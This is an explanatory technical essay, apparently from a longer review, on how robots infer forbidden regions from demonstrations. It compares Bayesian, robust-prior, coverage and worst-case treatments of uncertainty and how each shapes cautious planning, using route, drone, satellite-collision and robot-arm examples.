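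Giacomini and Kitagawa's family of priors avoids this problem because it varies only the part of the prior that the data cannot revise. For a Boltzmann driver with $\beta=1$, each of the eight constraints predicts different frequencies for the routes, so every group has a single member and each range shrinks to a single number. With a 10% prior and five trips, the posterior probability that d is closed is 34%. This precision depends on the assumed value of $\beta$, which the family does not vary. The family also does not protect against slow learning. At $\beta=5$ each range is still a single number, but the evidence takes hundreds of trips to outweigh the prior on d.

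### Whether the range is too wide to use

Critics can fairly object that a range from 0 to 1 does not help an agent decide whether to use d, and most of the places a robot might want to go could have such a range. Chou and colleagues made this point about their own earlier method, which planned only through space known to be allowed. For a robot arm in a cluttered home, the demonstrations would have to reach the limits of each of many constraints before any plan was guaranteed to be safe. Otherwise that space can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces, and there may be no plan that stays within it.

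The wider literature on prior ignorance contains a similar dispute. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) recounts the statistician Peter Walley's result that completely vacuous prior beliefs lead to vacuous posterior beliefs, whatever the data. Families of priors that are vacuous about only some questions do sometimes permit learning, but the paper finds that they can also fail when the quantity of interest is hidden and the observer sees only an imperfect sign of it, as when a doctor infers a disease from a test. It concludes that there are "serious doubts" about using such families in real applications. Constraint inference also has a hidden quantity of interest, since the observer sees where the driver goes but not which roads are closed.

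One reply is that the width is itself a finding, which a narrower answer would hide. Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to estimates of how the economy responds to monetary policy. Economists often restrict only the signs of some responses and use a conventional prior for the rest. The robust 90% regions all included zero, so even the direction of the effects was in doubt. When only signs were restricted, the standard results had depended largely on the conventional prior.

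They also propose a measure of how much information comes from the choice of an unrevisable prior. It is one minus the ratio of the ordinary Bayesian interval's width to the robust interval's width. For the drone whose control limit lies somewhere between 97.85 and 100, a robust 90% interval has to cover that whole range, because for any point left out, some prior in the family puts all its probability there. A 90% interval from a uniform prior covers nine tenths of the range, so the measure is 10%. A prior that put 90% of its probability on the top tenth of the range would give 90%.

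Another reply is to use a smaller family. Giacomini and colleagues discuss families that start from a benchmark prior the observer only partly trusts. An ε-contaminated family contains every mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0+\varepsilon\,q,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the benchmark, $q$ can be any prior, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of probability that the observer is unwilling to commit. With an optimal driver, a 10% benchmark for d and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the range for d is 9% to 19%. An agent can use such a range. If its threshold is 20%, it may take d, and if the threshold is 5%, it may not.

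That calculation applies the contamination only to how the prior divides probability between {a, b} and {a, b, d}, which the trips cannot change. Applying it to the whole prior instead gives a range for d of 0.8% to 93%. The range is this wide because the benchmark gives the two constraints a combined prior probability of only 1%, which a contamination of 10% can outweigh. A small doubt about the prior can therefore make the posterior very uncertain when the demonstrations show something that was improbable beforehand.

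A family can also contain every prior within a chosen KL divergence of the benchmark. If the observer again varies only the division within the group, a divergence of at most 0.05 from 10% allows anything from 2% to 21% for d. Like $\varepsilon$, the 0.05 has to be chosen, and neither number is easier to justify than a prior probability. Outside evidence provides a better basis for a family. If recorded closure rates in similar districts range from 5% to 15%, and closures are independent, the range for d stays at 5% to 15% after any number of trips by an optimal driver.

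Giacomini and colleagues recommend publishing the robust results next to the standard ones, which seems right for constraints too. An observer could report that d is closed with probability 10%, and that other priors could give anything from 0 to 100%. Readers would then see both the observer's best judgement and how little the trips support it.

The range also depends on the tasks, and a well-chosen task can reduce it to a single value. When roadworks raise the cost of c to 6, {a, b} and {a, b, d} belong to separate groups, so a single trip by an optimal driver narrows the range for d from 0–100% to either 0% or 100%.

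## What it means for caution to be calibrated

An agent's caution should match the real risk, and there are three standards for judging whether it does. The first is calibration, which requires that, across many worlds, a tenth of the cells an observer calls 10% likely to be forbidden are forbidden. The second is coverage, which is how often the observer's reported set contains the true constraint when that constraint is held fixed and the demonstrations are redrawn many times. A procedure has 90% coverage if the set contains the truth at least 90% of the time for every constraint in the hypothesis class. The third is guaranteed containment, which requires the set to contain the truth every time, for any constraint and any demonstrations that the assumptions allow.

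### One example, three standards

Suppose we know that a and b are closed, so only d is in doubt. There are 1,000 such districts, and d is closed in 100 of them. In each of the 1,000, an observer watches ten trips by a Boltzmann driver with $\beta=1$, who would use d on 27% of trips if it were open.

Where d is closed, all ten trips go through c. Where d is open, there is a 4.4% chance that none of the ten trips uses it, so this happens in about 39 of the 900 open districts. All ten trips therefore go through c in about 139 districts, and d is closed in 100 of those, or 72%. A Bayesian who starts with a 10% probability that d is closed also arrives at 72% after seeing the ten trips, and so is calibrated.

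A second observer, who has no prior, reports that d is closed if no trip uses it and open otherwise. This rule is always right when d is closed and right 95.6% of the time when d is open, so it has 95% coverage. However, 39 of the 139 closures it reports (28%) are false, so 95% coverage does not mean that 95% of reported closures are real.

A third observer reports that d is open if it has seen a trip through d, and otherwise leaves d undetermined. This observer is never wrong, but it gives no answer about d in the 139 districts where the question is hardest.

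### Why a correct Bayesian is calibrated

The count above works for any cell $x$ and any reported probability $p$. Let $p(\mathcal D)$ be the posterior probability that $x$ is forbidden after the demonstrations $\mathcal D$, and take all the recordings that lead to the same report $p$. If nature draws the constraint from the observer's prior and the demonstrations from the observer's likelihood, then

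$$P\big(x\text{ forbidden}\mid p(\mathcal D)=p\big)=\frac{\sum_{\mathcal D:\,p(\mathcal D)=p}p(\mathcal D)\,P(\mathcal D)}{\sum_{\mathcal D:\,p(\mathcal D)=p}P(\mathcal D)}=p,$$

because every term in the numerator contains the same factor $p$.

The proof holds only if the prior and the likelihood are both correct. If d is closed in 30% of districts and the driver is optimal, an observer who starts at 10% will stay at 10% forever, and d will be closed three times as often as they predict. A wrong $\beta$ also causes miscalibration, as it did for the analyst who mistook a careful driver for a careless one.

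Calibration is also easy to achieve without learning anything. If a tenth of all cells are closed, an observer who ignores the recordings and says 10% for every cell is perfectly calibrated. We should therefore also ask how far a method's probabilities move from the base rate.

Even a correct Bayesian can have zero coverage for some constraints. Suppose the driver is optimal and the observer's 10% prior probability that d is closed is right. After any number of trips through c, {a, b} has a posterior probability of 90%, so it forms a 90% credible set by itself, meaning a set that holds at least 90% of the posterior probability. However often we redraw the trips, this set always contains the truth in districts where d is open and never in those where d is closed. Its coverage is therefore 90% on average over districts, but zero for {a, b, d}.

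### Credible sets inside the range the data allow

Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, study this gap in models where the data leave open a range of values, called the identified set. They show that in large samples, Bayesian highest-posterior-density sets, which collect the most probable values until they reach the required probability, exclude parts of the estimated identified set. Frequentist confidence sets, which aim for coverage, extend beyond it.

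With enough data, the observer knows the identified set almost exactly, and within it the posterior follows the prior. Nine tenths of the posterior probability then fits into only part of the set. A confidence set must cover the rest as well, because the truth might be any value in the identified set. It must also include a margin outside the identified set, because the observer has only estimated its edges.

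This matters for safety in the drone example, where the control limit lies somewhere between 97.85 and 100. Under a uniform prior, the central 90% interval runs from 97.96 to 99.89. If the true limit is 97.90, the interval misses it, and more demonstrations like the first will never correct the error. A planner that used controls up to 97.96 would exceed the true limit.

Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the credible set together with an estimate of the identified set and information about the prior within the identified set. For a learned constraint, this would mean also publishing the undetermined region and the prior probabilities inside it.

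### Poor data and satellite collisions

Bayesian confidence can mislead even when the data identify the answer. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examine how operators decide whether two satellites are about to collide. The operators use tracking data to estimate how far apart the satellites will be at their closest approach, and treat the error in that estimate as normally distributed. They then compute the probability of collision as the probability that the true distance is less than $R$, the satellites' combined radius.

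Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the error in each direction. If the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability of collision is

$$1-e^{-R^2/(2S^2)}.$$

The table gives this probability for several levels of uncertainty, along with the probability when the best estimate puts the miss distance at five combined radii.

| Uncertainty, S/R | Estimate is a direct hit | Estimate is a miss by 5R |
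|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 3.5 | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 160 | 0.002% | 0.002% |

When the satellites are estimated to miss each other, somewhat poorer data raise the computed risk because a collision becomes harder to rule out. Even poorer data lower it, because the probability spreads over a larger area while the collision zone stays the same size. Aerospace researchers call this probability dilution. When $S$ is ten times $R$, the operator will always compute at least a 99.5% chance that the satellites are safe, even if they are heading straight for each other. Ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are metres across and the errors are usually hundreds of metres.

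A NASA group treats any computed collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would flag an impending head-on collision 91.2% of the time when the uncertainty is 10 times the objects' combined radius, and 64.8% of the time when it is 20 times. Above a ratio of 33.74, the threshold would never flag the collision, because the computed probability cannot reach 0.044% whatever the data. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, this means the threshold cannot flag a collision until the uncertainty falls below about 170 metres. A lower threshold would help at that ratio, but no single threshold detects collisions equally reliably at every level of uncertainty.

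### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that every continuous posterior with a bounded density has a version of this problem. For any true value $\theta$ and any $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ of values such that

$$\theta\notin A\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{data}\mid\theta}\big(\text{posterior probability of }A\ge 1-\alpha\big)\ge p.$$

Some false proposition is almost sure to receive a high probability. The proof uses a neighbourhood of $\theta$ so small that, in at least a share $p$ of data sets, the posterior cannot put more than $\alpha$ of its probability there. The proposition that the true value lies outside this neighbourhood is false, but in those data sets it receives a posterior probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

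The theorem applies to constraints with continuous parameters, such as the position of an obstacle, but not to the eight constraints on the four routes, because a posterior over a finite list can concentrate on a single member. Suppose a robot has an uncertain estimate of where a post stands on a line across a large hall, and it will hit the post if it passes within 25 cm of the post's centre. If the robot drives straight at the estimated position, the computed chance of a collision is 99% when the estimate's standard deviation is 10 cm, 20% when it is 1 m and 2% when it is 10 m. A planner that accepts risks up to 5% would refuse the first two and accept the third.

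### Bayesian replies

A Bayesian can reply that 2% may be the correct answer. If the post really could be anywhere in a wide band, only about one robot in fifty that crosses at that spot will hit it. The theorem concerns how often the data would give a warning if a collision were coming, while the posterior concerns how often a collision is coming when the data look like this. Balch and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the posterior arguably describes real frequencies when the prior does.

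Poor data also cannot lower the computed risk on average if the prior is a proper distribution, since

$$\sum_{\mathcal D}P(\text{collision}\mid\mathcal D)\,P(\mathcal D)=P(\text{collision})$$

however noisy the data are. Noise pulls every computed probability towards the base rate, down for pairs that seem to be colliding and up for pairs that seem safe. The operator loses the ability to tell which pairs are dangerous, and may do better to order more tracking than to act on the number.

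Another reply is that most of the false propositions are of no interest. For example, nobody plans a route based on the proposition that a wall is more than a millionth of a metre from its true position. Balch and colleagues agree that one has to check case by case whether the affected propositions matter, but argue that they clearly do in satellite tracking.

The first reply is persuasive when someone has measured the base rate, but much weaker for most learned constraints, because nobody has shown that half of all cells are forbidden or that obstacles are typical draws from a Gaussian process. If the prior isn't based on real frequencies, the stated 2% may not be correct for any population of worlds. Coverage also matters more when many agents face the same constraint. If a thousand cars share one map that wrongly shows d as open, all of them are exposed to the same mistake, and the map's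 accuracy in other districts doesn't protect them.

Balch and colleagues propose judging methods by a validity criterion, under which a method must not be likely to give a false proposition a high degree of belief. To meet it, they give up the rule that belief in a proposition and belief in its negation must add to 1. Belief then measures the support for a proposition, and plausibility the lack of evidence against it. For d with an optimal driver, the belief that it is closed would be 0 and the plausibility 1, which matches the range from a family of priors.

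For satellites, this means that the operator can keep the risk of collision below a chosen level by moving a satellite whenever the uncertainty ellipsoids overlap. These ellipsoids are the regions that probably contain each object. In two dimensions, a region of three standard deviations contains the true displacement 98.9% of the time, so if the operator responds whenever that region includes a possible collision, at most 1.1% of impending collisions go unnoticed, whatever the quality of the data. Poor data does lead to more false alarms, because when the standard deviation is 100 times the combined radius of the two objects, the operator must respond to every pair whose estimated miss distance is less than about 300 combined radii.

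### What guaranteed containment leaves out

The certainly allowed and certainly forbidden regions meet the strictest of the three standards, but they don't measure risk in the undetermined region. With an optimal driver, d is undetermined whether 1% or 90% of such roads in the district are closed. An agent that treats d the same way in both cases either avoids it needlessly at 1% or enters it recklessly at 90%.

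The method also gives no probability that its premises hold. If they fail in 2% of applications, the word "certainly" may be wrong in up to 2% of them. That would be unacceptable for a robot that must keep its failure rate below 0.1%.

Extra data can make such a failure more likely, because a single mistaken trip through a closed d makes d look certainly allowed. If the driver has a 1% chance of making that mistake on each trip, the chance of at least one mistake is 10% after ten trips and 63% after a hundred. A Bayesian whose likelihood allowed for such mistakes would become more certain over those hundred trips that d is closed, because a driver free to use d without penalty would have used it far more often.

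Extending containment to harder problems usually requires more assumptions. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (2025) infers constraints that involve several agents at once, such as a minimum distance between two robots, which methods for a single robot cannot infer. It assumes that the agents' behaviour forms a local Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by slightly changing only its own plan. Someone observing two drivers at a junction would therefore have to assume that both had obeyed the constraint and also that each had responded well to the other.

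### Choosing a level of confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, whose method lets the user choose a confidence level, defines a trajectory's score $\phi(\tau)$ as, for example, the fraction of people who would judge the trajectory safe. A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and produces a Beta distribution for the score. For a confidence level $\lambda$, the method replaces the unknown score with the value $\phi^*(\tau)$ that satisfies

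$$P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\big)=\lambda.$$

A higher $\lambda$ gives a lower score and therefore a stricter constraint, which more data can relax. Beta distributions with parameters (2, 1) and (20, 10) both have a mean of 0.67, but the second represents far more evidence. At 90% confidence, the score is 0.32 for the first and just over 0.55 for the second. The user can therefore keep collecting demonstrations until the constraint is loose enough for the agent to earn a required reward.

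The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks, with 50 runs of each experiment. At 70% confidence, the agents' violation rate fell below 30% for every robot except the pendulum, on which all the methods did badly. They also tried confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on a simulated walking robot, using 150 demonstrations. Violations and reward both fell as the confidence level rose, so raising it does make the agent more cautious.

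The violation rates do not establish their further conclusion that the inferred constraints are at least as strict as the true ones with the requested confidence. Suppose the true constraint is {a, b, d} and a method infers {a, b} in every run. The agent drives through c and never violates the true constraint, although the inferred one is too lax. If roadworks then raise the cost of c to 6, the agent drives through d instead and breaks the true constraint on every trip. Conversely, a poorly trained policy can break a constraint that the method inferred correctly.

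Even if the Beta distributions are accurate, the formula gives confidence about only one trajectory at a time. If the errors on ten trajectories were independent, 90% confidence in each would give a 35% chance that all ten scores were strict enough. In practice, the errors depend on one another, and the formula does not show how much.

The paper does include a direct measurement of calibration in an appendix. For each robot, the researchers simulated 250 permitted and 250 forbidden trajectories, sorted the network's probabilities into five bins, and computed the expected calibration error:

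$$\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{|B_m|}{500}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of trajectories in bin $m$. Their method had a lower error than the variational method of Liu and colleagues on four robots and about the same error on the pendulum.

This is useful evidence about the network's scores, but it does not test the 70% confidence level. The result also depends on the test's equal split between permitted and forbidden trajectories. Suppose 80% of the trajectories that score 0.8 in the test are permitted. In a setting where only a tenth of all trajectories are permitted, and the distribution of scores within each class is the same, that share falls to 31%. Each robot's true constraint is also fixed throughout the test, so the result covers different trajectories under one constraint rather than different possible constraints.

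### Noise, scarce data and wrong dynamics

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons an agent might break a constraint. One is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the environment, which would remain even if the agent knew the constraint perfectly. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few demonstrations.

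For the first, they train the agent to limit its conditional value at risk (its average cost in the worst cases) instead of its overall average cost. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1 on a tenth of its runs and 0 on the rest. Its overall average cost is 0.1, but its average over the worst quarter of runs is 0.4. If the limit is 0.2, an agent that applies it to the overall average accepts this policy, while an agent that applies it to the worst quarter rejects it.

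For the second, they generate extra training data. One network learns to produce trajectories like the expert's, and another produces trajectories like the learner's. In a grid world, the extra trajectories removed some of the false constraints that an earlier method had placed on cells missing from the demonstrations. But these trajectories contain no new observations of the expert, so they can also make the constraint network more confident without justification. If the generator wrongly extends the expert's behaviour into a forbidden cell, the constraint network learns to treat that cell as permitted.

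The table gives the share of runs that broke the constraint in three grid worlds where 1% of moves were random.

| Method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood network | 53% | 33% | 63% |
| Variational posterior | 35% | 33% | 45% |
| Xu and Liu | 13% | 9% | 34% |

When only 0.1% of moves were random, Xu and Liu's method still had the lowest violation rate in every grid, breaking the constraint in 9%, 7% and 38% of runs. It also earned the most reward before a violation in five of the six comparisons. These are large gains, but a 38% violation rate is far from safe.

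The main comparisons measure violations and reward, but do not check whether any stated probability is correct. A method can improve on both measures while its probabilities get worse, for example by training a more cautious policy on the same learned constraint. Xu and Liu acknowledge that they lack a rigorous theoretical analysis, partly because the exact set of feasible constraints is difficult to define when constraints may be hard, soft or probabilistic. Liu and colleagues' survey still lists epistemic uncertainty as a critical problem for the field.

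A correct constraint can also fail to keep an agent safe if the agent misjudges the effects of its actions. If a robot takes ten steps beside a forbidden cell, and in training each step has a 1% chance of slipping into it, the chance of at least one violation is about 10%. If the deployed robot slips 3% of the time, the chance is about 26%. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that such differences between training and deployment can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Its method trains the agent against an imaginary opponent that interferes with its movement, then adjusts the constraint until the resulting policy matches the expert's behaviour.

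This protects against a bad case, which is different from calibration. An opponent does not represent how likely each kind of slip is, so a robot whose dynamics have hardly changed may be far too cautious. If the real change is worse than anything the opponent could do, the robot may not be cautious enough.

### How to test calibration and coverage

Simulation makes it possible to measure calibration and coverage directly, because the experimenter knows the true constraint. A test could proceed as follows:

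1. Draw a few thousand constraints from a stated distribution, such as floor plans with obstacles of realistic sizes.
2. For each constraint, generate demonstrations and run the inference method on them.
3. Group the cells by the probability that the method gives them, and compare each group's average probability with the share that is actually forbidden.
4. Choose some of the constraints, including unusual ones, and generate several hundred new sets of demonstrations for each.
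5. For each chosen constraint, count how often the method's reported set contains the truth, and publish the lowest figure along with the average.

The third step measures calibration and the last measures coverage. An exact Bayesian method passes by construction when the drivers and constraints match its assumptions, so the experimenter should repeat the test with drivers who are more or less careful than the method assumes and with a different distribution of constraints.

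Measured calibration also depends on which cells the experimenter counts. Cells that the demonstrator visited are easy, and including thousands of them can hide bad errors elsewhere. The cells on a planner's chosen route are therefore worth counting separately. An exact posterior remains calibrated on those cells, because the planner's choice depends only on the data that the posterior is already conditioned on. An approximate posterior may not, since short routes tend to cross areas that the map wrongly shows as free.

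Such tests need many runs. With 50 sets of demonstrations, an estimate of 90% coverage has a standard error of about four percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes 900 sets. Small probabilities are harder to check. If we take one cell with a 1% probability of being closed from each of 1,000 independent worlds, we expect ten closed cells, with a standard deviation of about three. Adding cells from the same world helps less than adding worlds, because one misplaced wall can make all of its cells wrong at once.

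When the true constraints of past cases are known, conformal prediction can use a method's past errors to provide a guarantee for the next case. Suppose engineers have used a method to map obstacles at 19 sites and later surveyed the real obstacles. For each site, they calculate the smallest margin by which the learned forbidden region must expand to contain the real one. At the twentieth site, they expand the learned region by the second-largest of these margins. If the sites are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new site's required margin is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty. It therefore exceeds the chosen margin with probability at most 2 in 20, so the expanded region contains the real obstacles with at least 90% probability.

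This guarantee needs neither a prior nor a correct model of the demonstrator, and a poor inference method only widens the margin. It does need past sites with known constraints, which engineers who turn to demonstrations often lack. Simulated sites can replace them only if they are exchangeable with the real one. The 90% is also an average over sites, as in calibration, and does not give coverage for each constraint. If one site in ten has glass walls that the method always misses, the procedure can meet its guarantee and still fail at every one of those sites.

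## Acting on a point estimate, a posterior or a worst case

Suppose that, after five recorded trips through c, roadworks raise the cost of that route to 8. The agent can still reach the goal through c, which it knows is permitted. Going through d would cost 5, saving 3, but if d is closed, using it adds a loss of $V$, which could be a small fine or a wrecked car. Whether the agent should take d depends on $V$, on how it summarises the demonstrations, and on its rule for turning that summary into a plan.

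### Four decision rules

| Rule | The agent minimises | It considers only plans that |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the estimate | cost | avoid everything the estimated constraint forbids |
| Chance constraint | cost | are safe with posterior probability at least 1 − ε |
| Expected loss | cost plus V times the probability of a violation | reach the goal |
| Worst case | cost | avoid everything that any consistent constraint forbids |

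An agent that acts on a single estimate ignores $V$. If the estimate is {a, b, d}, the agent goes through c at a cost of 8, even if $V$ is close to zero. If the estimate is {a, b}, it goes through d even if $V$ is 1,000, although a 34% chance of closure would then make the expected cost 345. The agent takes no precaution against a real prohibition that the estimate leaves out. It can also be left without a plan, since an agent that believes {a, b, d} has no route if a landslide blocks c.

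An agent that satisfies every consistent constraint avoids d at any $V$, even if $V$ is 1 and d would cost at most 6. As long as the assumptions behind the consistent set hold, this agent never breaks the constraint, but it also has no plan once a landslide blocks c. An agent that minimises the worst-case cost always has a plan, but the plan can be strange. Suppose the driver was optimal, so a is certainly closed and d may be open or closed. With c blocked, a costs $2+V$ and d could cost as much as $5+V$, so the agent would choose a even though d may be open.

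A chance constraint with ε = 20% lets the agent use d if the chance of closure is 10% but not if it is 34%. The constraint does not depend on $V$ or on the saving, so it allows a 10% chance of a disaster but rules out a 34% chance of a trivial fine. It is infeasible when every plan exceeds the limit. The limit applies to the probability that a plan is unsafe, however often the agent repeats it. If d has a 10% chance of being closed, a hundred trips through it still have a 10% chance of breaking the constraint, but if d is closed, all hundred trips break it unless the agent notices.

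An agent that minimises expected loss prefers d to c when $5+pV<8$, where $p$ is the probability that d is closed. The break-even loss is therefore $V=3/p$. The same five trips give very different break-even losses under different assumptions.

| Model of the driver | Prior chance that each cell is closed | Chance that d is closed | Break-even V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 50% | 0.50 | 6 |
| Optimal | 10% | 0.10 | 30 |
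| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 50% | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 10% | 0.34 | 8.8 |

If a violation costs 10, only the observer who assumes an optimal driver and a 10% prior would send the agent through d.

The expected-loss rule always yields a plan, but it lets other losses outweigh a prohibition. When $V$ is below 6, driving through a has a total expected loss of less than 8, so the agent would rather break a constraint that is almost certainly real than take c. When the probability that d is closed is 0.50 or 0.83, d is never the best of the four routes, because a beats it at low $V$ and c beats it at high $V$. A designer who wants the agent to respect prohibitions regardless of the loss involved should first rule out everything that is almost certainly forbidden, then compare expected losses only in the undetermined region.

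An agent can also act on a range of probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that hold a set of possible evaluations and choose the policy whose lowest value across that set is highest. It argues that optimising the posterior average may be wrong when the agent's models are misspecified. If closure rates in similar districts put $p$ between 5% and 15%, such an agent uses 15% and takes d when $V$ is below 20. If $p$ could be anything from 0 to 100%, it takes d only when $V$ is below 3.

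### Planning with a belief over constraints

In their 2020 paper on uncertainty, Chou and colleagues built a planner around the chance constraint. Its belief $b(\theta)$ over the constraint's unknown parameters $\theta$ is the prior restricted to the consistent set. The probability that a plan $\xi$ is safe is the total belief in the constraints that permit it:

$$\Pr(\xi\text{ safe})=\int_{\Theta_s(\xi)}b(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

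where $\Theta_s(\xi)$ contains every consistent $\theta$ that permits $\xi$. This set can have an awkward shape in many dimensions, so the planner fills part of it with boxes. It searches for a plan and a group of boxes that together meet three conditions:

1. The boxes lie inside the consistent set and do not overlap.
2. The plan satisfies every constraint in every box.
3. The boxes make up at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the consistent set's volume.

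Under a uniform prior, probability is proportional to volume, so the plan is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ according to the belief. Chou and colleagues prove that every solution meets the original chance constraint. The solution may be suboptimal, because the best plan's safe set may not divide exactly into boxes.

The planner can also choose the safest plan by making $\varepsilon$ as small as possible. Among the four routes, it would then always choose c, even if c cost 8,000. Alternatively, it can minimise the plan's cost divided by its probability of being safe. Route c then scores 8, while d scores 5.6 if its chance of closure is 10%, 7.6 at 34% and 10 at 50%, so the agent takes d when that chance is below 37.5%. The ratio makes sense when a failed attempt does little harm. If every attempt costs the same and succeeds with the same probability, the ratio equals the expected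 total cost of trying until one succeeds. But it does not include $V$, so using it would be reckless for a robot that a single collision could destroy.

When a sensor detects a violation or finds free space while the robot is moving, the planner removes the constraints that no longer fit, rescales the belief and plans again. The robot can learn something new only where its path enters undetermined space, so the planner can often prepare contingency plans for those places in advance. When the constraints or dynamics are too complicated for boxes, the planner uses samples from the belief instead, and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

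### Three robot tasks

In the payload task, the drone carrying a load of unknown weight must also pass an obstacle of partly unknown size. No plan of 30 time steps, the number allowed, can satisfy every constraint consistent with the observed behaviour, so no plan is guaranteed to be safe. The belief-based planner searched for the safest plan and returned one that flies over the obstacle, high enough to clear it at any possible size, but risks exceeding the limit on the drone's control input.

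Chou and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. One sampled possible constraints and enforced them all, adding more until no plan could satisfy them. The other, an optimistic planner, avoided only ground known to be forbidden, plus a small margin, and replanned after each violation.

In the maze task, a drone had to fly through a cluttered space. Five demonstrations had revealed five obstacles but little about their sizes, leaving 30 unknown parameters. The drone could sense obstacles within two metres. Its planner minimised the ratio of control effort to safety and was compared with two other planners, a guaranteed-safe one and an optimistic one that treated unknown space as free.

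The third task used the robot arm that had learned about a shelf and then hit an unmodelled box. The baselines were a planner that used neither the demonstrations nor the assumption that obstacles are box-shaped, and an optimistic planner that removed each blocked movement from its map and tried again.

| Task and measure | Belief-based planner | Alternative | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload: average violations | 0.54 ± 0.94 | 1.30 ± 1.36 (sampled constraints) | 9.10 ± 4.65 |
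| Maze: control effort | 1.28 ± 0.27 | 6.29 (guaranteed safe) | 5.51 ± 1.65 |
| Arm: joint movement in radians | 8.19 | 18.24 (no demonstrations) | 143.31 |

In the maze, the guaranteed-safe planner avoided every place that any consistent constraint might forbid, so its route was long. The optimistic planner flew into a gap between two known obstacles, although one demonstration suggested the gap was blocked, and usually had to turn back. The belief-based planner avoided that gap but cut through another uncertain area that an obstacle was unlikely to extend into.

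Chou and colleagues limited the maze planner's risk by requiring the drone to see each doubtful place before reaching it and always have a braking path that was safe under every possible constraint. A wrong guess therefore led to a detour rather than a crash. The planner used probabilities to choose a direction and worst-case reasoning to decide when to brake, which seems better than using either for both.

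### Tests drawn from the planner's own belief

For the payload and maze tests, Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints uniformly from the consistent set, which gave the planner an advantage because it assumed the same distribution. In the payload task, the first plan satisfied 69.1% of the possible constraints, and the contingency plans satisfied between 55% and 98% of those that remained after each violation. These figures imply an average of about 0.53 violations, and the predicted frequencies closely matched those observed over 500,000 trials. The match confirms that the planner computes its probabilities correctly, but it doesn't show that the planner's prior is realistic.

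Real obstacles may not follow a uniform distribution. Chou and colleagues also tried a prior that gives more probability to larger obstacles, and the planner then kept further away from the uncertain area. A fairer test would compare both priors on obstacles from real rooms. The difference in the maze result is probably large enough to hold under a moderately wrong prior, but the advantage over sampled constraints in the payload task is less certain. The arm's collision with the box is partly an exception, since the belief did not include the box, but it was a single scene.

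*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the general argument that if a designer gives an agent a prior, that prior is part of the algorithm, so it makes little sense to evaluate the agent relative to it. The paper proposes judging the agent by the beliefs of the designer or a third party instead.

The probability in a chance constraint can also be a frequency rather than a degree of belief. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) takes the probability over planning problems drawn from an unknown distribution, so a failure level of 5% means that at most one problem in twenty should fail. The paper deals with unknown robot dynamics rather than unknown constraints, and its method requires independent example problems from the same distribution.

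### Trading expected return against tail risk

Expected loss gives a rare disaster only as much weight as its probability, while a worst-case rule ignores probability altogether. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a rule in between, which they call BROIL. It uses a posterior over reward functions, and it covers constraints if a violation enters the reward as a penalty. For a policy $\pi$ and an uncertain reward $R$, let $\psi(\pi,R)$ measure how well the policy does. BROIL maximises

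$$\lambda\,\mathbb E[\psi(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)].$$

The second term is the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of the posterior. The agent optimizes only the overall average at $\lambda=1$ and only the tail average at $\lambda=0$.

On the four routes with $\alpha=0.95$, the tail is the worst 5% of the posterior. If d is at least 5% likely to be closed, it is closed throughout the tail, so the tail cost of using it is $5+V$. The break-even loss is then

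$$V=\frac{3}{1-\lambda(1-p)}.$$

The four break-even losses of 6, 30, 3.6 and 8.8 become 4, 5.5, 3.3 and 4.5 at $\lambda=0.5$, and all become 3 at $\lambda=0$. Concentrating on the tail therefore makes the decision less sensitive to the prior, but at $\lambda=0$ the agent treats a 10% chance of closure the same as an 83% chance.

A related measure, the value at risk, reports only the outcome at the edge of the tail. Brown and colleagues object that it ignores how bad things get beyond that edge, a weakness it shares with the chance constraint, and that finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard. The conditional version is much easier to optimise because it has the form

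$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_\sigma\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\sigma-X)\big]\Big).$$

With a finite sample of rewards, the planning problem becomes a linear program over how often the agent takes each action in each state. A laptop could solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

One of their tests concerned machines that are expensive to repair but may suffer costly damage if left unrepaired. Damage was cheap on average, with a long tail of high costs that grew as the machine aged. The agent that maximised expected return never repaired anything. With $\lambda=0$ and $\alpha=0.99$, the agent always repaired the oldest machines and sometimes repaired those of middling age. Agents with intermediate values of $\lambda$ gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in the tail.

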